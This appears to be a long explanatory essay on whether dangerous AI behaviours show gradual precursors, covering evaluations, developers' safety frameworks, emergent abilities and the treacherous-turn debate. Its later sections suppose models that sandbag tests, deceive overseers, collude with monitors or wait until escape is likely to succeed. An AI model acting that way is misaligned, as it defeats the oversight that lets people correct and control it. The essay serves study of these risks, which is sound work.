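# Dangerous AI behaviours that may appear without gradual precursors

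## How tests of weaker models are used to foresee danger

Companies that build advanced AI systems test each new system before they release it, and some governments and independent groups test it too. They use the results to judge whether the system is dangerous and to forecast what later systems might do. If a weak version of some harmful behaviour appears now, developers have time to prepare before a later system shows the strong version. This forecast works only for behaviours that have a weak version. Many do, but for some, partial success may look exactly like failure, and tests could then reveal nothing worrying until very shortly before the danger arrives.

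In this field, a *model* is a large neural network that a developer has trained on text, code and often images, and then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. An *agent* is a model combined with software that lets it act over many steps towards a goal someone has set, for instance by running programs or editing files. Because the weights are a file, a developer can run the same model many times at once, and each running instance is a *copy*. Copies share their abilities and tendencies, but each works from its own inputs and has no information about the others unless some channel connects them.

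### What testers measure

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do at its best. Many are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model and change their approach as they learn what works. The testers can be AI models, and they can target the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company tests the isolation of a sealed research environment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside it, or to contact agents from which they should be isolated.

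What a model can do differs from what it tends to do, which researchers call its *propensity*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats ability and propensity as separate lines of evidence about sabotage. A developer might show that its models are unable to carry out sabotage unnoticed, or that they lack the propensity to deceive and sabotage. Inability is easier to argue from because a true inability holds in all circumstances, while a model's tendencies may depend on circumstances that testers never thought to try, including whether the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic therefore expects early arguments of this kind to "rely heavily on capability limitations".

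A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. *Elicitation* is the effort to rule out the second explanation by trying better prompts, adding tools, allowing more computing time or training the model further on the task. How hard testers should try depends on who else will be trying. Anthropic once fixed the effort as a share of computing power (1%), but in October 2024 it replaced that rule with a requirement to match what adversaries would probably invest. Google DeepMind reasons the same way about misuse in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), but makes an exception for AI research. It doubts that any outsider would work much harder than its own staff at getting a model to do AI research, so it may simply look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

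A model may also perform below its ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for either elicitation that overcomes the problem or a deliberately pessimistic estimate of what the model would otherwise have scored.

### The argument from inability

For several years, low test scores were the main justification for releasing models. In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a Transformer article from around the start of 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, explained that companies implicitly relied on poor benchmark results to show that their models were safe. The reasoning was that a model that does badly on a biology quiz can hardly help anyone build a biological weapon. The article calls this "safety through incompetence". This approach prompted a surge of benchmarks, red-teaming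 and uplift studies, which test whether people carry out dangerous tasks more effectively with AI help.

Models quickly reached or approached human scores on tests of scientific knowledge. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written so that a web search would not answer them, came out in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. Lab-Bench, a test of biological laboratory skills, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its questions about correcting faulty lab instructions, against roughly 79% for human experts with internet access. A high score on such a test does not make a model dangerous, as the publication Transformer noted, but developers can no longer cite the test as evidence that the model is safe. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, predicted that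 within the year developers would no longer be able to argue that their models were safe because they were incapable of harm. Developers would then have to show that close monitoring would prevent a capable model from causing harm.

OpenAI said much the same about itself in April 2025. Until then it had drawn confidence from its models' "own limitations", but it expected that to end soon, writing that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Foresight becomes more valuable after such a change, because a company needs safeguards in place before it has a model that requires them.

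### Precursors

A *precursor* is a weaker or partial form of a behaviour, or a component skill that the behaviour needs, which testers can observe before the full behaviour is possible. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, treats precursors as "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform a certain harmful action. It arranges them on a gradient, from basic abilities far from any danger threshold to ones close to it.

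Apollo saw two uses for precursors. The first was early warning, in which developers would report a precursor to government AI safety institutes as soon as they found it, before releasing the model, and the institutes would warn one another. Reports of precursors further along the gradient would be more sensitive, and access to them more restricted. The second use was as a tripwire, with a company committing in advance to particular safeguards once a particular precursor appeared. Such a commitment is more specific, and easier for outsiders to check, than a promise about a distant catastrophic ability.

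A model that lacks a "but for" skill cannot do the harmful thing. Having the skill shows much less, because the skill is necessary but may not be sufficient. A model might have every skill on the list and still be a long way from the behaviour, or a single step from it. Apollo's gradient is therefore a stronger claim than the "but for" definition, because it requires the skills to arrive in a rough order, with later ones nearer to the danger. That seems reasonable for a skill like laboratory troubleshooting, but it is harder to place a model on the gradient when it lacks only a partner or an idea.

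### Early warnings in the developers' frameworks

The main developers have written the same hope into their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that this version tied levels of capability to required safeguards and included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready, and that frameworks of this type later served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies with such policies. Most of the companies describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities and compare test results against them.

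They differ a lot in what they count as a sign that a threshold is near.

Google DeepMind has the most explicit procedure. Version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, defines "Critical Capability Levels", each of which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. Lower "Tracked Capability Levels" cover less severe harm. The company runs what it calls early warning evaluations to judge how close a model is to each critical level. It also sets an "alert threshold" for each one, at which a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the threshold to keep what it calls a safety buffer. It may also move the threshold after a model has reached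 it, if staff judge that the danger is still distant. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it relies heavily on the judgement of those staff.

One of the levels Google tracks is close to what Apollo calls a "but for" skill. It concerns stealth (getting around basic oversight) and situational awareness (discovering and using relevant facts about the setting in which the model runs). A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. From then on, Google periodically assesses the risk from the model's use both inside and outside the company.

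Anthropic's early policy called for a 6× buffer between a tested model and the threshold, with full assessments at every 4× increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. If a test starts to register a behaviour at some level of effective compute, and the behaviour becomes dangerous at six times that level, a developer that tests at every fourfold increase is certain to run at least one test in between. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the 6× figure, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to keep itself running and spreading without human help, into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards.

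Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, moves further away from fixed numbers. Anthropic states that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is under control. It does give criteria for automated AI research. Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would meet the threshold, as would a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly came from automation. This rule involves some forecasting, because the company may act on a doubling it only expects. Anthropic has revised the threshold more than once in 2026 and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". The company also suggests that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure might be worth adding.

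Version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025) defines two levels of capability: "High", which significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical", which creates a new kind. For AI self-improvement, the High level explicitly serves as an early warning. If a model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would, acceleration may be starting, and by then the company should have made much of its investment in safety for the Critical level. The Critical level has a leading indicator, a research agent better than any human scientist, and a lagging indicator, a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The lagging indicator would be a poor warning, because the acceleration would already have lasted several months.

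Under the same framework, OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if, among other criteria, it is measurable, meaning that a test exists or could exist whose results closely follow the potential for harm. OpenAI does not fully track collusion between a model and the other models that oversee it, but places it in a "research category" on undermining safeguards. For that category, it proposes making safeguards robust to whatever ability or propensity testers have discovered. If testers cannot discover any sign of a behaviour until it is complete, this requirement cannot lead to stronger safeguards beforehand.

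OpenAI used its two-rung system in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessment of an unreleased model called Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra*, it had concluded from further tests that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Between the two announcements, it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until they met stricter security rules, and that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. This is a fair example of detection before release but a less impressive one of foresight, because the evaluations that prompted the response were of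 Astra itself, and OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards when the model already existed.

### The assumption of gradualness

People often draw two conclusions together from these tests. The first is that if thorough testing finds no dangerous ability in a model, that model is probably safe to use. Google DeepMind's framework makes nearly the same inference, since it treats a model below every threshold as an acceptable risk. This inference requires little more than good elicitation.

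The other conclusion is that because today's model shows little of the behaviour, the next one will not show all of it. Alert thresholds, buffers and gradients of precursors all depend on this inference, which assumes gradualness. That assumption has three parts. First, the test must respond to partial ability, so that a model halfway to the behaviour scores differently from one that is nowhere near it. Second, ability must grow in steps smaller than the buffer. Third, the test must include whatever turns ability into harm. If the harm also requires several copies of the model acting together, or a method that no model has yet found, a test of one model's skills may miss it.

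The 6× buffer works only if the test starts to detect a behaviour at a sixth of the dangerous level. If the test detects the behaviour only once it is fully developed, there is no buffer, however often the developer tests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, cites "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why the company's safety arguments cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Yet two months later OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits that would use perplexity as one measure, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It tends to improve smoothly as models grow, which makes it attractive as a common scale, but it can warn of a particular danger only if that danger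 changes with it. OpenAI did propose using it alongside other evaluations, and developers would have to rely mostly on those to foresee behaviours that appear without gradual precursors.

The assumption that weaker models will show early signs of danger looks doubtful for four kinds of behaviour. First, some tasks that an agent might attempt are worthless until the last part is complete. Second, coordination among many copies of a model could have a large effect when all of them take part, but almost none when only one does. Third, a model able to hide messages in ordinary text would have no use for that ability without a reader that shares the convention. Fourth, a model might have every skill a capability requires except one particular idea, and so show no progress until it finds that idea and gains the whole capability at once.

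## What it means to lack gradual precursors

How much warning a behaviour gives depends on the test and on how much each model improves on the last. If a model succeeds at something once in fifty attempts, ten trials will usually show no successes, while a thousand will almost certainly show some. The same behaviour may therefore have gradual precursors under one test but not under another.

### The warning margin

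A model with ability *a* has a chance *p(a)* of succeeding on any one trial. In *n* independent trials, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The test detects the behaviour from the ability at which this chance reaches an agreed level, say 95%. The behaviour becomes dangerous at the ability where *p* reaches a danger level, which depends on the harm. The *warning margin* is the range of ability between those two points. A behaviour lacks gradual precursors, relative to that test, when ability can rise across the whole margin in one model generation, so that testers find nothing in one model and its successor is already dangerous.

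Suppose that testers run 100 trials and that the behaviour is dangerous once a model succeeds half the time. The testers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success if the model's true success rate is about 3%. The gap between 3% and 50% is easiest to measure in odds, the ratio of successes to failures, because odds can keep multiplying while a probability cannot exceed 1. To cross the gap, the odds must rise about 32-fold, from about 1:32 to 1:1. If each generation of models multiplies the odds by 4, this takes about 2.5 generations, and developers will test at least two models that show the behaviour in a weak form. If each generation multiplies the odds by 40, it takes slightly less than one generation, so some model would probably still fall within the gap, but developers could no longer count on that.

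The result is sensitive to both inputs. With 1,000 trials the detectable rate falls to 0.3%, and at 4-fold growth the margin lengthens to about 4.2 generations. The danger level can also be much lower than 50%. Someone who can freely retry thousands of times might do serious harm with a model that succeeds 1% of the time. Such a model has a 37% chance of no successes in 100 trials, so the margin of a 100-trial test is negative, meaning the danger starts before the test can reliably detect it. Repeated sampling and fine-tuning, discussed later, are ways to find behaviour below the detectable rate.

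### Why measured success can jump

A sudden rise in test results can have at least four causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

The score may be too coarse to show gradual improvement. A tester who marks ten-digit answers as right or wrong gives the same zero to a model that gets nine digits right as to one that gets none. The skill may have been growing steadily, and partial credit would reveal it.

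Ability may also rise continuously, but so steeply that it passes through every intermediate level between one generation of models and the next. Scoring the finished models more finely does not reveal those levels, but testing more often might, for example on checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training.

Sometimes the threshold is outside the model. A motion that needs a majority fails with 49% of the votes just as it does with 10%. A model's skill at gathering votes could grow slowly, and testers could measure it accurately at every stage, yet the consequences would still arrive all at once. Testers could use those measurements as a warning only if they knew where the threshold was.

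Finally, the model may be able to do something but rarely or never attempt it. The success rate that testers observe is how often the model tries multiplied by how often it succeeds when it tries. A model that would succeed 80% of the time, but tries in only one trial in a thousand, has a 92% chance of never showing the behaviour in 100 trials. Any change in its prompt, tools or training that leads it to try more often will then look like a sudden gain in ability. The model may be holding back deliberately, a possibility that belongs to the argument about unannounced danger, but it may also fail to try for innocent reasons.

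### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers first argued about these jumps in harmless skills such as arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. They listed dozens of examples. On a set of simple sums, the score of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average, while models of 70 to 280 billion did far better.

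One of their cases shows the risk of explaining failures too confidently. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on a test of word meanings even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a larger model of the same general design. Another case fits the pattern of abilities that testers miss because they don't use the right prompt. Asking models to write out intermediate steps before answering improved their scores on maths problems, but only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, so anyone who tested the largest models without asking for those steps would have underestimated them.

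The warning margin helps to judge how sudden such a jump was. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) repeats well-known figures for three-digit addition: 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The odds of a correct answer rise about 9-fold in the first step and about 46-fold in the second. In a test of 100 sums, the 13-billion-parameter model would almost certainly have got at least one right, so the jump did have a precursor, though only just. A developer that went straight from 6 to 175 billion parameters would have had a 37% chance of seeing no correct answers from the smaller model on the same test.

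Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their argument, that many small improvements can look like one sudden one if testers give credit only for an exact match. On six tasks they measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the correct answer, and found that the loss was falling even in small models whose scores were flat. They still thought exact-match scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, which have no long answers to match. They also could not predict from the loss at what model size a jump would come.

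A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the objection into a theory in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Language models produce text in tokens, short pieces such as a word or a few digits. The theory assumes that the chance *p* of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, and that the tokens are independent. The chance of getting an answer of *L* tokens entirely right is then *p*ᴸ. For a five-token answer, a *p* of 0.5 gives about 3%, 0.8 gives 33% and 0.95 gives 77%. The average number of wrong tokens for the same three models falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, without a jump. They acknowledged that the independence assumption is false, but the curves it produced looked much like the published ones.

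They then tested the theory on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted token errors instead of exact matches, the sharp rise became smooth. When they kept exact-match scoring but generated many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, because increasing *n* lowers the detection point. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two strict scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed jumps. The researchers also created jumps on purpose in some small image networks. The networks' error fell smoothly with size, but when the researchers counted only the images that a network reproduced to within a chosen error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported jumps were products of the analysis, but they did not rule out real ones.

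Berti and colleagues find the improvement less smooth than claimed. They point out that the plot for the larger question sets uses a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise in accuracy from below 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. This is a fair objection to the claim that jumps "evaporate", but it does not affect the finding that small models were already scoring above chance.

The most serious reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and compared test scores with pre-training loss instead of model size. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two of exam questions and two of maths word problems), scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell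 to about 2.2, then began to climb. The turning point remained when the researchers re-scored the two exam sets with continuous measures.

One of these measures, the Brier score, had seemed to support the opposite view because it improved before the turning point. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to each option, so lower is better. For a question with four options, a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Du and colleagues found that the models had not beaten that figure before the turning point. Their scores could improve because they became less confident in wrong answers, even if they got no better at picking the right one.

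This is good evidence that a finer score will not always reveal gradual progress, but much weaker evidence that danger can appear suddenly. Scores rose gradually after the turning point, so a developer that tested often enough would have seen mediocre results before good ones.

Chance in training may produce some of the remaining jumps. In a revised version of their survey, Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition. Near the size at which the ability appeared, models of the same size fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. In further experiments on language models, the two clusters persisted under a continuous score. This makes forecasting harder because a developer usually trains only one model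 at the largest size. If that model fails, another run of the same size might have succeeded, and the developer has no cheap way to find out.

The survey also covers contrary evidence from Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed more than 5,700 models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This finding makes it harder to treat jumps as the normal pattern. However, the analysis pools many families of models, and if each family jumped at a different size, the average could still look smooth.

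By 2026, few strong arguments remained for the view that the choice of metric explains every apparent jump in behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that it explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during single training runs. For instance, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous sharp changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Researchers still do not know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

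### When the harm itself is all-or-nothing

The argument about metrics is less helpful for foreseeing danger than it seems. Researchers can choose to give partial credit for a sum, but they can't choose whether a partly correct attempt causes harm. If damage occurs only when all *L* parts are right, its probability is roughly *p*ᴸ, which a smooth count of wrong parts doesn't measure. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people care about. Berti and colleagues give an example of how much metrics can differ. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 has made only one token error, but its answer is 7,000 too low.

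The metric argument offers some hope of a warning, because testers who can measure *p* in models that never complete the task may be able to calculate when complete success will arrive. In the five-token example, a 100-trial test of whole answers first detects success when the model gets about half of the tokens right, whereas someone who tracked tokens would also have seen all the earlier progress. The rate of complete success reaches 50% when the model gets about 87% of the tokens right.

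To use this method, testers need to know how the smooth measure translates into complete success. This is easy for sums, where the number of tokens is known and errors are not too strongly correlated. It is much harder for a long task in an unfamiliar setting, where one mistake may cause several others, or the model may notice and correct it. Wei and colleagues had this difficulty even with simple benchmarks. They could see from the loss that small models were improving, but not when the improvement would affect the score.

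### Hidden progress during training

Abrupt changes also occur during the training of a single model, and researchers can examine the model's internals to see what preceded them. The clearest example is *grokking*, in which a model fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only after much more training. Barez and colleagues describe the standard case, modular arithmetic, which is addition on a clock face. Accuracy on the training sums quickly reaches its maximum, while accuracy on unseen sums stays near chance for many steps and then rises sharply.

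Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed the inner workings of such models and found that the fully trained ones did the sums with trigonometric identities. They then measured how much of this method was present in saved checkpoints, and found that it had grown gradually throughout the flat period while the model relied on memorised answers. The sharp rise came when the general method was complete and the memorising parts faded. So the mechanism behind the behaviour developed gradually, even though the behaviour itself had no visible precursor for most of the training.

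Parity problems show why a learner's behaviour can reveal so little about its progress. The learner sees a string of random ones and zeros and must say whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. A learner that has identified all but one of these positions still scores no better than one that guesses at random, because the digit at the remaining position flips the answer half the time. Barak and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn parities and, together with the work on grokking, established that networks can make hidden progress during training while their performance stays flat.

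Neither example transfers easily to large language models. Grokking experiments use small, closed problems and repeat the same data many times, and Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that their quantitative results carry over to large-scale training. Nearly all of the evidence for internal early warnings is also retrospective, because researchers usually study the completed mechanism first and then look for its beginnings in earlier checkpoints.

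### Forecasting from an internal precursor

Researchers understand the internal precursor of one skill well enough to use it for prediction. If a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, a language model can guess "Lovelace" by finding the earlier "Ada" and copying what followed. It does this with *induction heads*, components that attend to whatever came after the previous appearance of the current token. Induction heads rely on simpler components called previous-token heads, which attend to the token immediately before the current one.

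*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues (2022). Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads formed and the model became much better at using earlier text. Previous-token heads, a simpler component, had developed first. Olsson and colleagues also built the previous-token step into the design of some models. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it sooner, which suggests that the simpler component is a prerequisite.

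In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used this order of events to predict when copying would appear. Howe trained 45 small models on an artificial language. Thirty differed only in the random seed. The other fifteen could not develop copying, ten because their training text contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. An alarm went off when a model's previous-token score passed a fixed level.

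The alarm preceded the skill in all thirty models that could learn it and never went off in the fifteen that could not. The median lead was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. Models with earlier alarms also acquired the skill earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only about 50 steps of notice. The models copied a little before the sharp rise, but the timing of this early copying had almost no relation to when the full skill arrived (a correlation of −0.03), which is the result most relevant to red-teaming.

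Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new models. For each model, the rule predicted a 300-step window in which the model would acquire the skill. The prediction was correct for 10 of 10 models with a different width and density of repetition, and for 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language. This is more impressive than a fit to old data, but the task was not very hard. All the original models acquired the skill between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so even guessing the same step for every model would have been roughly right.

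The rule also failed in two ways. First, in a language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the alarm went off in all ten models that could never learn to copy. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring some early copying behaviour. Second, halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between alarm and skill. A proportional rule, in which the alarm comes about 84% of the way to the skill, worked better and passed a further test on five new models.

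The study is small. One author tested one harmless skill on one graphics card and registered the predictions in the author's own public repository. The same order of events also appeared in three separate families of publicly available models of up to about a billion parameters. A developer of the largest models would face harder conditions. It trains one model at a time and has no versions with the ability blocked, so it cannot measure how often its alarm would be wrong. More importantly, it would need to know which component to watch, and most dangerous capabilities have no known internal precursor.

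## The argument that danger could arrive unannounced

Developers who have no internal sign to watch must rely on what their models do. Several writers on AI risk have argued that, for the worst dangers, behaviour will reveal little until it is too late. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Below some level of ability, a model gains nothing from the behaviour.
2. Weaker models therefore do not attempt it, or they attempt it and fail without leaving a trace.
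3. Models improve in steps, and a single step can take a model from below that level to above it.
4. The absence of the behaviour in weaker models is therefore weak evidence about stronger ones.

Even if models' skills improved smoothly for years, a dangerous behaviour might not appear until a model was capable enough to succeed at it.

### The treacherous turn and "before and after"

The best-known version is the *treacherous turn*, described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's scenario, a weak AI cooperates more as it gets smarter, then takes control "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) divides the scenario into three stages. At first the AI can do only simple tasks, so the difference between its goals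 and people's has no practical effect. At an intermediate level it discovers the difference, realises that people would reprogram it or shut it down for acting on its own goals, and learns to pretend to share theirs. Finally it can stop people from doing either, so it no longer needs to pretend.

The pretence may not be necessary. AI researcher Ben Goertzel's (2015) review essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, mentions a variation from Bostrom's book in which the AI becomes smart enough to find new and nastier ways of achieving its goals. An AI with the goal of making people smile might serve them sincerely for as long as good service was the best method it could find, and testers who looked for deception during that time would find none.

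Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a broader argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can learn from their mistakes only until an AI becomes able to defeat humanity. After that, a serious mistake would be fatal, so methods that could be tested only on weaker AIs have to work the first time on a stronger one. The argument doesn't assume that the AI is deceptive, only that some difference between the two periods makes the earlier tests misleading. This makes it harder to refute than Bostrom's argument, but also vaguer.

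### Waiting and inability

In an ordinary test, a model that cannot carry out a behaviour looks the same as one that is waiting for a better chance. Suppose that a model pursues some goal, and that by the standards of that goal a successful attempt at the behaviour is worth *G* and carrying on with its assigned work is worth *V*. A failed attempt is worth nothing, because people then shut the model down. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *pG* on average, so the model should make one only when *p* is greater than *V/G*. This requires only that the model's behaviour vary with its chances in this way, not that the model have feelings.

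Suppose *V* is 90% of *G*. A model that judges its chances accurately makes no attempt when they are 10%, 50% or 89%. Once they pass 90% it acts, and the first attempt anyone sees will probably succeed. A second model with the same skill that ignored its chances would have tried all along, and testers would have seen it fail nine times out of ten at first and later about half the time. Good judgement can therefore remove precursors that testers would otherwise have seen.

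Thorough elicitation can help testers tell whether a model lacks a skill or is waiting to use it. A waiting model may well succeed when asked directly, because the request removes the penalty for trying, whereas a model that lacks the skill will still fail. But a waiting model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, perhaps because it expects a good score to lead to tighter controls. Testers can also create what looks like a safe opportunity and see whether the model takes it, although a model with good judgement may recognise the trap.

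The chance of success also rises if people monitor the model less closely or give it access to more systems. A waiting model could therefore start to misbehave without any gain in skill, and comparing it with weaker models would not have helped anyone predict this.

### Small versions often pay

Many harmful behaviours bring some benefit even at low levels. A model that cheats on one task in a hundred, for example, will score slightly better than an honest one. Developers train models by reinforcement, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely to recur. If a small version of a behaviour earns rewards, it should therefore become more common during training, and testers should be able to watch it grow. This is a strong reason to expect precursors of cheating and flattery.

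A model with long-term aims might turn down a small gain to protect a larger one. If cheating would gain it 1% of *V* but carried a 5% chance of a shutdown, cheating would not be worthwhile. But this reply is weak for a model that only tries to finish its current task, because it has no larger gain to protect.

A better reply is that some behaviours, like entering a password, achieve nothing unless they are complete. Training never rewards a partial version of such a behaviour, so the full behaviour would have to come from skills that the model learned for other reasons, such as planning or programming. A model could therefore succeed without any visible practice, but testers can still measure those skills separately.

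### Weak models may stumble first

The claim that weaker models will not try, or will fail invisibly, is easier to attack. Baum and colleagues contrast Bostrom's view with one they attribute to Goertzel, that an AI with undesirable values will reveal them through its behaviour before it is able to hide them. Goertzel had not named this view, so Baum and colleagues called it the *sordid stumble*. They report his reasoning that a "web of lies" quickly becomes complicated, and that people, who would still be smarter than the AI and in control of it, would see through the lies.

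Goertzel's original argument, by contrast, was mainly about what AIs will learn. In a post for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel proposed that if people consistently teach human values to an AI as it grows towards human-level intelligence, it will very probably come to hold those values, because a learner with limited resources would find it simpler to have the values than to fake them. Early warning depends on a separate question, which is whether people would catch an AI that had learned something else.

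Goertzel also assumed that the AI would have little more computing power than it needs to satisfy its teachers. This assumption looks doubtful for current systems, because developers often let models reason at length before they answer. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, a journal version of the argument, Goertzel concedes that the thesis is far from proven but considers it more solid than the premises behind Bostrom's fears.

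Goertzel's post grew out of Richard Loosemore's argument that serious faults should show up early. Suppose an AI would one day try to make people happy by drugging them, while fully understanding that nobody had meant this. Loosemore asked why the same fault had not already led it to write a sonnet when told to stack two blocks. This is a good reason to expect early signs from an AI that ignores what it understands about its instructions, but a much weaker one for an AI that follows instructions as long as doing so serves its own goals.

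Weak models need only be overconfident occasionally for the stumble to occur. Suppose a model acts only when it estimates its chance of success at 90% or more, but its real chance is 1%. If it overestimates its chances this badly once in every 100,000 uses, then over ten million uses it will make about 100 attempts and fail in about 99 of them. Widely used models run often enough for even such rare misjudgements to appear.

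However, those occasions are not independent. Copies of a model tend to share its errors, so if the model is generally too cautious, all its copies will be too. Someone also has to notice the failed attempts. Baum and colleagues point out that a deceiver's success depends on both its skill and how hard people try to detect it, so a clumsy one may succeed if people make little effort.

They also include the dispute in a risk model, in which the chance of catastrophe is the product of six probabilities. One of these is the chance that people fail to contain the AI, calculated as a weighted average of what the two views imply. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 90% if Bostrom is right and 20% if Goertzel is. Someone who found the two views equally plausible would use 55%. Even complete confidence in the stumble would make the total risk only 4.5 times lower than complete confidence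 in Bostrom's view, so the stumble would have to be very reliable before anyone could depend on it alone.

Goertzel saw no reason to think a treacherous turn especially likely, and suggested studying the possibility in AIs below human level. Researchers could do this by building a small artificial world in which even a weak model could succeed through treachery. They could learn which kinds of model tend to wait before acting, and under what conditions, but not how capable such a model would have to be before it acted in the real world.

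### Smaller steps between models

Developers can test a model before it is finished. In the earlier example of a 100-trial test, a 40-fold rise in the odds of success between finished models could carry a behaviour past the whole warning margin. If the developer also tested three checkpoints, spaced evenly in ability between the two models, the odds would rise only about 2.5-fold from one test to the next, and at least three tests would fall within the margin.

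Testing at frequent checkpoints can give early warning if a model tries and fails. But a model that waits until it has a 90% chance of success never goes through a stage where it tries and usually fails. However close together the checkpoints are, the behaviour will be absent at one and present at the next. Frequent tests would still be useful if the first success did no harm outside the test, because they could catch the change soon after it happened and before release. They would also track the underlying skill as it grew, unless the model hid it.

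Testing checkpoints also cannot reveal capability gains that come after training. A developer may later connect the model to new tools, let it run for longer or deploy many more copies, and any of these changes could take it past the level at which it becomes dangerous.

### How often technologies have jumped

If large jumps are rare in technology generally, it is reasonable to doubt that AI will make one exactly where it would be most dangerous. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in the history of inventions from ships to superconductors. The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

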